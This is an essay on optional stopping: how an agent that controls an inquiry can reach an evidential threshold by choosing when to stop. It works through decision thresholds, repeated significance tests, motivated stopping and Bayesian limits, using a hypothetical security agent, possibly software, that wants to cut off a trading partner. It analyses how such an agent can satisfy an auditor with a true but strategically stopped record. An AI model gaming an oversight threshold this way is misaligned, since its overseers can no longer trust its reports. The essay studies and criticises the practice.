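# Reaching an evidential threshold by choosing when to stop an inquiry

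## Thresholds for action and the choice to stop looking

An evidential threshold is a standard of evidence that an agent must meet before it may act. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, physicians start a risky treatment only when the disease is probable enough, and researchers commonly claim a finding only when a result passes a statistical test. Whoever gathers the evidence often also decides when there is enough. An agent that wants to act can therefore raise its chance of meeting the threshold, without forging or hiding anything, by stopping the inquiry when the evidence looks favorable and continuing when it doesn't. Statisticians study this practice as optional stopping, economists model it as a way of persuading a regulator, and philosophers of science disagree about whether it changes what the evidence supports.

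Suppose an agent, either a security officer or a piece of software, looks after a company's network connection to a trading partner. The company has authorised it to cut the partner off once the evidence that the partner is attacking reaches a set standard. The agent can sample traffic, read logs, scan for malicious code and ask other firms what they have seen, and each step adds an item to a record. Afterwards a verifier, perhaps an auditor, uses the record to check whether the agent met the standard. The agent's stopping rule, written down or not, determines after each item whether the inquiry ends or goes on. Suppose also that the agent would like to cut the partner off.

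### Setting the standard from the costs of error

Where should the company put the threshold? One answer comes from pricing the two possible mistakes. Write q for the probability that the partner is attacking, A for the cost of cutting off an innocent partner (wrongful action) and I for the cost of leaving an attacker connected (wrongful inaction). Cutting off is a mistake only if the partner is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × A. Leaving the connection open has an expected cost of q × I. Cutting off is the cheaper course when (1 − q) × A is less than q × I, which rearranges to:

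q > A / (A + I)

If a wrongful cut-off costs $900,000 in lost trade and penalties, and a missed attack costs $100,000 in repairs, the threshold is 900,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.9. At that probability, cutting off the partner and leaving it alone both have an expected cost of $90,000. At 0.8, cutting off has an expected cost of $180,000, against $80,000 for leaving the partner alone. At 0.95, the figures are $45,000 and $95,000.

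The rule is best known for its use in law. Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, traces it to a 1968 article by John Kaplan on how juries should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies the same nine-to-one ratio to criminal trials. It also notes that the threshold is 50% when the two possible errors are equally bad, which many theorists take to be the civil standard of proof. With a ratio of ten to one, the threshold is 91%. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, applies this reasoning to preventive sanctions, which authorities impose on people for what they are likely to do, a situation rather close to the network agent's.

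Critics have long objected that the formula counts only the harm from mistakes, although correct decisions have value too. Including that value can change the threshold a lot. In one set of figures that Jellema takes from the legal scholar Lillquist, a false conviction is still ten times as bad as a false acquittal, but a correct conviction counts as a positive good, and the threshold falls from 91% to 83%. A medical version of the formula avoids this problem. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the model from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980). In that model, the harm of treatment is the difference between treating and not treating a healthy patient, and the benefit is the same difference for a sick one. Each quantity therefore already compares a mistake with the correct decision. Likewise, the company's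 $900,000 has to be the difference between cutting off an innocent partner and leaving it connected, and the $100,000 the difference between leaving an attacker connected and cutting it off. If the costs are measured this way, the short formula accounts for all four outcomes.

With a threshold of 0.9, the company should expect at most a tenth of its cut-offs to be mistakes, if the agent's probabilities are accurate. The number of attacks it misses, however, depends on the mix of cases that arise, so the threshold does not fix the ratio of wrongful cut-offs to missed attacks.

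### From evidence to probability

To know whether the probability has reached 0.9, the agent needs a way of turning evidence into probability. It begins with a prior, the probability of attack before it takes the evidence into account, and ends with a posterior, the probability afterwards. What connects them is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the partner is attacking than if it is innocent. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of attack divided by the probability of innocence:

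posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. The logs contain a burst of failed log-ins that is three times as probable from an attacker as from an innocent partner, which raises the odds to 9 to 7, a probability of about 0.56. A scan then finds a fragment of code that is seven times as probable under attack, which raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. The two items have a combined likelihood ratio of 21, the figure in Koppl's table for a prior of 0.3 and a standard of 0.9. With a prior of 0.1 the agent would have needed a ratio of 81, and with a prior of 0.5 only 9.

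Multiplying like this is legitimate only if the items are independent of each other, both assuming the partner is guilty and assuming it is innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two cameras pointed at the same spot. If a passer-by who merely resembles the defendant appears on one recording, the same person will probably appear on the other, so counting both recordings in full exaggerates the case.

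### Three kinds of threshold

The company could state its standard as a probability, but organisations also use other kinds of standard, and the choice of when to stop looking affects each kind differently.

A significance level is the maximum p-value allowed for a result to meet the threshold. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that the partner is innocent. If innocent partners produce at least as many failed log-ins as today's on three days in a hundred, today's p-value is 0.03, which is below the customary level of 0.05. An agent that chooses one such test beforehand will cut off an innocent partner at most one time in twenty. The false-trigger probability is this chance of meeting the threshold when the hypothesis that would justify action is false.

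A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the partner is 95% likely to be attacking. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, stresses that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how large the difference can be, using an example of blood found at a crime scene. An unrelated person would match the blood 5% of the time, the true source would always match, and the prior probability that the defendant is the source is 1%. After a match, the probability that the defendant is the source rises to about 17%.

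A threshold can apply to the posterior probability, as in the company's rule of 0.9, or to the likelihood ratio. The two are equivalent when the prior is fixed, but not when priors differ. Koppl points out that under a standard of 0.7, jurors with a prior of 0.8 would convict on a likelihood ratio of 0.58, which means the evidence favours the defendant. A minimum likelihood ratio above one rules this out, because the inquiry itself must then produce incriminating evidence. An agent with honest probabilities cannot reach a high posterior as often as it likes by choosing when to stop, because the prior limits how often that can happen.

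A documentary requirement is met when the file contains a certain item, such as a signed report or one outside source confirming the attack, regardless of how probable the attack is. The agent might ask ten firms whether they have seen hostile traffic from the partner, hear from nine that they have not, and get its confirmation from the tenth. The requirement is then met, even with all nine denials in the record. To prevent this, a rule-maker can also require that the evidence be complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal theorist Dale Nance argues that a verdict should rest on all the evidence one would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation. Others would keep the probability threshold and lower the probability when the evidence is one-sided or incomplete.

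### True evidence and a chosen stopping point

The agent at 0.9, with its two items of evidence, could run one more check, on whether the partner had scheduled maintenance that would explain the odd traffic. A result favouring innocence would cut the odds from 9:1 to 3:1 and lower the posterior to 0.75, so the agent would no longer be permitted to act.

The agent could avoid that in several ways. It could record a maintenance check that never took place, which is forgery. It could run the check and leave an unwelcome result out of the file, which is selective reporting, or gathering evidence and then withholding part of it. Or it could see that the total so far is high enough and not run the check. This is optional stopping, which means looking at the evidence gathered so far before deciding whether to stop. Its counterpart, selective continuation, means extending an inquiry or rechecking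 a result because the evidence so far is unwelcome. For example, if the code scan had come back clean, the agent might have run another scan, and it could have filed both results openly.

A verifier who saw everything the agent saw would catch the forgery and the omission. In the cases that matter here, the agent only stopped early or looked again, and the verifier would find that everything in its file is true and that nothing it gathered was left out.

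Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to report their analyses, their p-values and all their data collection decisions, which surely include the decision to stop collecting. By that standard, an agent that discloses all its evidence still leaves out something relevant if it doesn't say why it stopped looking.

### Motivated stopping and motivated continuation

An agent can behave this way without scheming. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed in 1991 that people hold welcome and unwelcome claims to different standards. When they would like a claim to be true, they ask "Can I believe this?", and almost any claim has some evidence to support it. When they would like it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?", and almost any body of evidence has a flaw that lets them answer no. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) connects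 the two questions with the length of the search. People tend to cut the search short when they ask the first question and to search thoroughly when they ask the second, which makes them more likely to find the flaws.

Their own experiment tested a related claim, that people who dislike a rule look harder for exceptions to it. They told each of 44 students that they were either high or low in "emotional lability", roughly the strength and changeability of one's emotions. The students then had to test the hypothesis that everyone of one type in a particular group had died early. They saw four cards, each representing a member of the group, with emotional type on one side and early or late death on the other, and picked two to turn over. The right choice is the card naming the type in question and the card marked "late death", since only those can reveal an exception. When the hypothesis was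 about their own type, 46% of the students chose correctly, compared with 10% when it was about the other type. The difference is striking for so small a sample, but because the students had to pick exactly two cards, the task measured where people look for evidence and could not measure when they stop looking.

In the short essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, discusses how people decide when to stop looking for evidence. He notes that people in most laboratory experiments are given their evidence, whereas someone buying a house looks at one after another and at some point decides they have seen enough. That decision can be biased like any other. People with a hidden motive to prefer the best current option have a motive to stop and choose it, while those with a hidden motive to reject it have a motive to wait for more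 evidence. Yudkowsky's example of the latter is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker and paid consultant to tobacco firms, who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer.

Yudkowsky advises suspecting motivated stopping when someone stops searching after reaching a comfortable conclusion, even though plenty of evidence could still be gathered quickly and easily. He advises suspecting motivated continuation when the evidence favors an unwelcome conclusion and someone decides that more is needed, particularly if the additional evidence would be hard to get and slow to arrive, and waiting for it lets them put off an uncomfortable action.

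Yudkowsky's sign of motivated stopping fits the network agent well, but his sign of motivated continuation fits it less well, because he has in mind people who continue in order to put off acting. An agent that is reluctant to cut the partner off might call for a six-month study. An agent that is eager to do so but has fallen short of the threshold will prefer the quickest recheck available, because it gives another chance to reach the threshold. A reader's comment on the essay describes a case of the second kind. The mathematician Lazzarini estimated pi by dropping needles on a ruled surface and got six decimal places right. In the commenter's reconstruction, he worked in batches of a size that could produce the fraction 355/113, which is very close to pi, and kept running batches until it came up.

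### What an honest inquirer would do

Such signs are hard to interpret because inquirers with no motive to reach either answer also stop at thresholds, and should. Gathering evidence takes money and time, and sometimes carries risks. Pauker and Kassirer derived two threshold probabilities of disease for a physician who has a test available. Below the lower one, the physician should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the physician should treat without testing. Between them, the physician should test, because only there is the result likely enough to change the decision to justify the test's risks.

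The same calculation applies to the maintenance check. Suppose it is the only check left and comes back clean for 75% of innocent partners and 25% of attackers. If the probability that the partner is an attacker is 0.9, a clean result occurs three times in ten and lowers that probability to 0.75. Cutting the partner off would then cost an expected $225,000 and leaving it connected $75,000, so leaving it connected saves $150,000. Because this happens three times in ten, the check is worth $45,000 on average. If the check costs $10,000, an honest agent will run it whenever the probability is between about 0.78 and 0.95, and will stop outside that range.

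So an honest agent also looks again when it is just short of the threshold and stops when it is comfortably past it. The two agents differ at 0.9, where the honest one runs a $10,000 check worth $45,000 to the company and the eager one stops. But if the check cost $50,000, or if the attack would do enough damage while the check ran, the honest agent would also stop at 0.9, with the same two items in its file.

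## Reaching a significance threshold by testing repeatedly

Suppose the company replaces its probability standard with a significance test. The agent may cut the partner off once a test of the partner's traffic gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. Each day the agent runs the test on all the traffic collected so far, and it cuts the partner off the first time the result is significant. The agent leaves out no traffic and makes no errors in calculation, but an innocent partner's risk of being cut off is now well above 5%.

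The term "optional stopping" comes from a dispute over extrasensory perception. In the 1930s, Joseph Rhine's laboratory at Duke University tested whether people could guess cards they had not seen. According to *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023), the laboratory stopped testing each person once their success rate looked statistically significant, and then combined the scores of successive people. The Duke mathematician Joseph Greenwood introduced the term in 1938 while looking for a way to correct for this. William Feller's 1940 critique of the experiments brought the problem to the attention of mathematical statisticians.

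### Why a second look adds errors

Suppose the agent monitors 1,000 innocent partners and tests each one twice, on day 10 and again on day 20 with all twenty days of data. On day 10, about 50 partners produce a significant result by chance. Testing only on day 20 would also produce about 50 significant results, but only about 17 partners have significant results on both days, so the second test adds about 33 new ones. An agent that acts on either result cuts off about 83 innocent partners, an error rate of 8.3%.

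By the same arithmetic, the results for 33 of the 50 partners the agent cut off on day 10 would no longer have been significant by day 20, but the agent never learns this because it has already stopped.

The 17 overlapping cases arise because the second sample contains the first. If the agent had used only fresh data on day 20, the two results would be independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Course slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe independence as the worst case and note that tests after 10 and 10,000 observations are nearly independent, because the first ten observations hardly affect the later total.

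In *Statistical methods for linguistic research*, Vasishth and Nicenboim (2016) simulated a practice they had seen among linguists, in which researchers run a batch of participants, test for significance, and run another batch if the result is not significant. The error rate was about 15%. Their plot of the test results has bumps just beyond the cut-offs for significance, where results landed that would have fallen short without the extra batches.

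### How the error rate grows

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated the error rates for longer series of tests in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. They wrote that nobody had previously been able to say how likely a significant result was within the first 50 tests, or whether the problem became noticeable only after a very large number. The middle column below gives the rates for equally spaced, two-sided tests on normally distributed data. A two-sided test counts a large deviation in either direction as significant. The right-hand column gives the rates for k tests on separate samples, calculated as 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

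| Number of looks | One growing sample | A fresh sample each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | nearly 100% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces the 1969 values for 10 to 100 looks, and lecture notes by Zhang extend the series to 1,000. A second look raises the error rate by two-thirds, and ten looks nearly quadruple it. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining this to physicians in a two-page note. The note also gave the stricter significance level that would bring the error rate for ten looks back to 5%.

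The error rate depends on the type of data. If each observation is a yes or no, like a coin toss, Ludbrook's table gives 5.5% after 10 looks and 22.7% after 100. These rates are lower than those for continuous data because the p-value can take only certain values. Five heads in a row have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so no result can be significant before the sixth toss. For continuous data, recent simulations agree closely with the 1969 values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a 2026 review of statistical reform, simulated a comparison of two groups of pupils with a test after every ten pupils per group. The error rate was 19.5% after 10 looks and 37.6% after 100, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end.

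### Certain success, but very slowly

The table's last row follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm. Let z be the distance between the sample average and the value expected under the null hypothesis, measured in standard errors. A two-sided test is significant at the 0.05 level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the null hypothesis is exactly true, z wanders around zero as the number of observations n increases. The theorem states that the largest values it keeps returning to are close to

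√(2 ln ln n)

and that the same holds, with a minus sign, on the negative side. This expression grows without limit, so z will eventually pass 1.96, or any other fixed cut-off, with probability one. Feller raised the point against the card-guessing experiments. Herbert Robbins made it again in 1952 in a paper on sequential experiments, and in 1954 Francis Anscombe described the practice as sampling to reach a foregone conclusion.

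The expression grows very slowly. It reaches 1.96 at about 900 observations, 2.58 (the cut-off for a significance level of 0.01) at about a trillion, and 3 at about 10³⁹. These figures describe the scale of the fluctuations, and a particular inquiry may first reach the threshold much sooner or much later. With a stricter significance level, however, an inquirer can need an impractical number of observations to be almost certain of reaching it.

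There is also a simpler way to see why success is certain but slow. If each look uses a thousand times as much data as the one before, the results are nearly independent and each has a 5% chance of being significant, so the chance of failing every time shrinks toward zero as the looks continue. But starting from ten observations, the fifth look would need ten trillion, and the chance of having succeeded by then would still be only about 23%.

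Testing more often raises the chance of reaching the threshold, within limits. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people choose between pairs of randomly assembled profiles, such as political candidates. The simulated respondents chose at random, so any significant result was a false positive. With a test after every 10 respondents, starting at 100, the false positive rate reached about 35% by 2,500 respondents. In a longer simulation with 1,479 tests, it passed 90%, but that took 100 million respondents.

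An agent with a limited budget therefore gets most of its advantage early. Going from one look to ten adds about 14 percentage points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 16 and requires 900 more batches of data. Old data hold the agent back because every disappointing batch stays in the average and the next batch has to outweigh it. Discarding the old data would give the much higher rates in the right-hand column, but if the agent also left them out of the file, it would be reporting selectively.

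Even slow growth in the error rate matters where data are easy to collect. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) covers A/B tests, in which companies show different versions of a web page to different visitors. In its simulations, the error rate was more than double the nominal level at 10,000 observations, a common size for such tests.

The guarantee of eventual success also requires the null hypothesis to be exactly true. If an innocent partner's traffic is slightly cleaner than the standard used in the test, z drifts away from the hostile side in proportion to the square root of n. This drift eventually exceeds the fluctuations, so the agent may never get the result it wants, however long it samples.

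### Combining peeking with other choices

Repeated testing produces more false positives when combined with other kinds of flexibility. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect, usually with 20 observations per condition, and counted how often a researcher with certain freedoms could find at least one result significant at the 0.05 level.

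| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| A. Use either of two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Drop one of three conditions, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% |

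They also simulated a researcher who tested more often, starting with 10 observations per condition and testing again after each additional one, up to a maximum of 50. This researcher found a significant effect 22% of the time.

"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment run to show what flexibility in collecting and analyzing data could produce. The researchers "found" that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). Without an adjustment for the age of each participant's father, the p-value was 0.33. They had also left out the results for a third song, and had analyzed the data after every session of about ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop.

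The 60.7% figure overstates what an agent could achieve through stopping alone. Peeking by itself accounts for the 7.7% and 22% figures. If a researcher drops a condition or an outcome measure from the report, a verifier with the complete file could find the omission. Peeking omits no data, since the final sample includes all the earlier observations.

Choosing an analysis based on the data can also raise the error rate, even when every analysis is reported. A researcher may run only one analysis, but would have run another if the data had come out differently. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call such choices forking paths. Automated analysts face a similar problem. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) simulated two tests of whether two drug products are equivalent, each with an error rate close to 5% on its own. An analyst that ran the second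 test whenever the first failed had a higher error rate.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists at American universities about practices such as peeking for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). About 56% admitted having at some point decided whether to collect more data after checking if the results were significant, and about 16% admitted stopping earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for. The figures were 58% and 23% in a second group, for whom the researchers promised to donate more to charity if the answers were truthful.

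The larger increase for early stopping suggests that people were more reluctant to admit it. But respondents were asked only whether they had *ever* done these things, so we can't infer from the survey how many published results depend on them. Looking at the data before collecting more doesn't imply bad faith either. Ludbrook considers it reasonable when researchers planned their sample size carefully but had little confidence in the estimate. He objects to researchers who guess at a sample size and keep adding experiments until the p-value reaches 0.05. He writes that colleagues are surprised when he criticizes them for this.

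### Lazzarini's needle

Stopping at the right moment can also make an estimate look more precise than it is, as Lazzarini's estimate of pi illustrates. In his 1901 report, the needle was 2.5 cm long and the lines were 3 cm apart. The probability that such a needle crosses a line is 5/(3π), or about 0.53, so the throws give an estimate of pi:

π ≈ (5 × throws) / (3 × crossings)

Lazzarini reported 1,808 crossings in 3,408 throws, which gives an estimate for π of exactly 355/113, or about 3.1415929. An estimate from that many throws would typically be off by about 0.05. One more throw would have changed his estimate to 3.1408 if the needle crossed a line and 3.1425 if it did not.

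The unusual total of 3,408 throws fits the suggestion that he worked in batches, since it equals 16 × 213. For 213 throws, the formula reduces to 355 divided by the number of crossings. The first batch produces the necessary 113 crossings about 5.5% of the time. If it doesn't, a second batch may bring the total to 226 crossings, and so on.

A person who committed in advance to 3,408 throws would have about a 1.4% chance of getting exactly 1,808 crossings. Someone who checked after each batch of 213 would have about a 29% chance of reaching the fraction by the sixteenth batch, without faking or omitting any throws.

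This is a reconstruction, and Lazzarini may have gone further and invented data. Lee Badger, who re-examined the experiment in 1994, found that the other totals Lazzarini reported were also suspiciously close to their expected values.

### When repeated testing does not inflate the error rate

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that critics exaggerate the problem. In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020), he accepts that someone who can test without limit is sure to reach significance against the hypothesis of exactly no difference. But one of his arguments is that many researchers want to know which way a difference goes, and the rule "test until significant" does not determine that. The result may support their theory or contradict it, and a second researcher who follows the same rule may get the opposite answer.

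This is correct for someone who stops at a significant result in either direction. If there is no real difference, the 37.4% error rate for 100 looks splits into 18.7% of inquiries ending with a false result in each direction, so the rule does not favor either answer. But false results in both directions are much more common than with a single test, which would produce only 2.5% in each.

The agent that wants to cut the partner off has no reason to stop when the traffic looks significantly *cleaner* than normal. It can keep sampling and wait for the result to turn around. Its chance of a false alarm over 100 looks is then slightly above 18.7%, because some inquiries that first reach significance on the clean side later cross to the hostile side. With unlimited sampling, an agent that stops on either side gets the hostile result half the time, but one that ignores clean results is certain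 to get it eventually, because the law of the iterated logarithm applies to each side separately.

Rubin's other argument is that an error rate belongs to a particular claim. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) compares optional stopping to throwing a 20-sided die until it shows an eight. If the eight comes up on the twentieth throw, the probability of an eight on that throw was still 0.05, although the probability of at least one eight in twenty throws is 0.642. Similarly, a researcher who reports a significant result from 300 participants makes a claim about samples of 300. In Rubin's view, the relevant error rate is for an imagined series of studies with 300 participants each, and the unreported tests at 270, 280 and 290 do not affect it.

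The argument works when each test supports its own claim. If the agent tests twenty partners once each and acts only against those whose test result is significant, each innocent partner faces a 5% risk of a false positive, regardless of the other nineteen tests. The chance of at least one mistake is much higher, but no decision about a single partner depends on it.

It fails when any one of several tests is enough to justify the same decision. Rubin agrees that the error rate rises in that case, and notes that three independent tests at the 0.05 level have a combined error rate of 14.3%. The company's rule works this way, because a significant result on any day permits the agent to cut off the same partner. A casino that lets customers keep throwing until they get an eight has to budget for the 0.642 probability, whatever the odds on the winning throw. For the same reason, a company whose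 agent tests daily for ten days should expect to cut off about 19 of every 100 innocent partners, even if each report mentions only the final test.

Rubin also points out that many false conclusions arise from something other than chance. A test may detect a real difference that has an uninteresting cause, which the researcher then misinterprets. For example, an innocent partner's traffic might differ slightly from normal because the partner uses an unusual backup system. With enough data, even a single test planned in advance would probably detect the difference, and the agent could cut off the partner without having peeked.

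## Reaching a probability threshold

If the company returns to its original threshold, a 0.9 probability of attack, unlimited sampling no longer makes a false alarm certain, even if the agent still checks the total after every item and acts as soon as it can. If the agent's probabilities are sound, most innocent partners are safe however long it samples.

### Why an agent cannot plan to become more confident

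In the earlier maintenance check example, a clean result occurs three times in ten and lowers the probability of an attack from 0.9 to 0.75. The other seven times, the result counts against the partner and raises the probability to about 0.964. The average is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.964 = 0.9, which is the agent's starting probability.

A coherent agent can't design an inquiry that raises its own expected posterior. If it expected a check to raise its probability to 0.95 on average, it would already have grounds for a probability of 0.95. Choosing when to stop doesn't help, because the average is the same wherever the agent stops. The agent can only choose how the possible results are spread around that average. Starting from 0.3, it might try to finish at 0.9 fairly often and close to zero the rest of the time.

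Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for this property by treating the beginning of a model's written reasoning as the prior and the end as the posterior, then checking whether beliefs move predictably further in the direction they already leaned. An agent whose beliefs moved this way could reach 0.9 just by reasoning for longer, and the limits derived below would not apply to it.

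In a London discussion published in 1962, Peter Armitage asked whether someone who sampled for long enough could be sure of misleading a Bayesian, just as they could be sure of getting a significant result. The statistician Leonard Savage answered that this was as impossible as building a perpetual-motion machine.

### How often the agent can reach the threshold

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld worked out the limits in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996). Let p be the prior probability of an attack, q the threshold, and r the chance that the inquiry ever reaches it.

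When the inquiry reaches the threshold, the probability of an attack is at least q. The chance that the partner is an attacker *and* the inquiry reaches the threshold is therefore at least q × r. But this can't be more than p, the chance that the partner is an attacker at all. So q × r ≤ p, or:

r ≤ p / q

Among the inquiries that reach the threshold, at most a fraction 1 − q involve innocent partners. The chance that the partner is innocent and the inquiry reaches the threshold is therefore at most (1 − q) × p / q. Dividing by 1 − p, the prior probability of innocence, gives the limit on the false-trigger probability:

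false-trigger probability ≤ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

Nothing in the derivation depends on when or why the agent stops, so both limits hold for every stopping rule.

D. Kerridge published a version of the second limit in 1963, for hypotheses that are equally probable at the start. Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, fills in the missing steps and extends the proof to unequal priors. In the running example, the agent needs a likelihood ratio of 21 to get from 0.3 to 0.9, so every record that reaches the threshold is at least 21 times as probable from an attacker as from an innocent partner. The probabilities of all these records add up to at most 1 if the partner is an attacker, so they add up to at most 1/21, or about 0.048, if the partner is innocent. In general, the limit is one divided by the likelihood ratio the agent needs. Savage had used the same principle in 1962, and the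 biostatistician Jerome Cornfield returned to it in 1970. The underlying mathematics is an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939.

The table gives the limits for a prior of 0.3. In a complete inquiry, the agent continues until it knows for certain whether the partner is attacking.

| Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest chance of reaching the threshold | Highest false-trigger probability |
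|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 231 | 0.303 | 0.004 |
| Complete inquiry | | 0.30 | 0 |

If 300 of 1,000 partners are attackers, a complete inquiry into each partner would lead the agent to cut off exactly those 300. With a threshold of 0.6, an agent that stops at the right moments can cut off up to 500, including 200 innocent partners. At 0.9 it can cut off 333, including 33 innocent ones, and at 0.99 only 303, including three. An eager agent therefore gains much less from choosing when to stop as the threshold rises.

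The highest false-trigger probability also depends on the prior. At a threshold of 0.9, it rises from one in 21 to one in six if the agent starts at 0.6 instead of 0.3. These figures use the agent's own prior, so an onlooker with a different prior would calculate different ones.

### When the agent attains the limits

To reach both limits, the agent must eventually catch every attacker and stop only at exactly q. It can come very close if each item of evidence is weak and it can keep sampling indefinitely. A single check could also reach both limits if it flagged every attacker and exactly one in 21 innocent partners.

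When evidence comes in larger steps, the agent has less chance of reaching the threshold for a false hypothesis. Savage described an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone draws balls one at a time, replacing each, and hopes to reach a likelihood ratio of at least 10 in favor of the urn being mostly red. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so it can be 9 or 27 but nothing in between. The person needs to draw three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever doing so is 1/27, well below the limit of 1/10.

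Suppose the agent's log entries work the same way, and three-quarters of an attacker's entries look suspicious, compared with a quarter of an innocent partner's. Starting from 0.3, the agent reaches 0.6 when suspicious entries outnumber ordinary ones by two, 0.9 when by three, and 0.99 when by five. The false-trigger probabilities are 1/9, 1/27 and 1/243. The first is about 0.11, far below the limit of 0.286 in the table, while the last is almost equal to its limit.

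Checking more entries also helps the agent much less than it did with significance tests. Among innocent partners whose entries ever raise the probability to 0.9, about 87% reach it within the first nine entries. After that, an innocent partner's ordinary entries have usually lowered the probability too far for a run of bad luck to raise it to 0.9.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated 10,000 series of fair coin tosses and calculated the likelihood ratio in favor of a biased coin after every toss. Each series ended when the ratio reached 20 or after 500 tosses. The ratio reached 20 in 4.2% of the series, below the theoretical limit of 5%.

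The psychologist John Kruschke ran a similar test with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio for hypotheses that may cover many possibilities, such as every degree of bias a coin could have, each weighted by its prior probability. Kruschke simulated 1,000 series of up to 1,500 tosses of a fair coin. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) reports that the rate of false rejections leveled off at just over 20% when he used the Bayes factor to decide when to stop, but headed toward 100% when he used significance testing. An error rate of 20% is still high, but even a lax threshold can limit the chance of error. A required ratio of 3, for instance, allows a false-trigger probability of up to a third.

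### Priors that do not add up

The formulas require a prior probability between 0 and 1, which some widely used priors don't provide. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a partner's average traffic is worse than the company's standard. The agent has no idea what the average is, so it gives equal weight to every value from minus infinity to plus infinity. The total weight is then infinite, which makes the prior improper. Statisticians often use such priors because Bayes' theorem usually still produces a posterior that adds up to 1.

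For normally distributed data, this prior gives a posterior probability of "worse than the standard" equal to one minus the one-sided p-value, so a threshold of 0.975 corresponds to a z of 1.96. If a partner's traffic exactly matches the standard, z is certain to pass 1.96 eventually, and the agent will then reach its probability threshold. The formula p / q can't rule this out, because the prior puts infinite weight on both sides of the standard, which leaves p undefined.

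A prior that is broad but proper restores the limit, but only on average. Savage discussed an unknown mean whose prior is spread widely around zero. If the mean is negative, the chance of ever raising the odds that it is positive tenfold is at most a tenth. Yet he conceded that if the mean is only very slightly negative, a determined sampler is almost sure to succeed. Both statements hold because the prior made a mean that close to zero very improbable. For the company, the false-trigger limit is therefore an average over all the kinds of innocent partner the prior describes, and a partner that only just counts as innocent could face a much higher risk.

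Some improper priors are harmless. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018), by Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, shows that posterior odds can keep their meaning under any stopping rule when the improper prior covers certain quantities that both hypotheses share. These quantities can include how much measurements naturally vary.

The derivation also relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of getting one of an infinite list of possible outcomes equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Savage and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti required this only for finite lists. Their weaker rule, finite additivity, permits a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each ticket has zero probability of winning although one must win.

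Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that foregone conclusions become possible if probabilities are merely finitely additive. For example, suppose each partner's software displays a whole number. An attacker's number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. An innocent partner's number comes from the same distribution with probability 1/21, and otherwise from a fair lottery over the positive whole numbers. Because the lottery gives each number a probability of zero, an attacker is 21 times as likely as an innocent partner to produce any given number. The agent therefore knows before it looks that its probability of an attack will rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

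The proof fails here because, if the partner is innocent, the probabilities of the individual numbers add up to only 1/21, even though the software is certain to display one of them. No real device could run such a lottery, so the example poses little practical risk to the company. The example matters to philosophers who want to know which assumptions ensure that coherent agents can't be led to a foregone conclusion.

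### Models that leave out the truth

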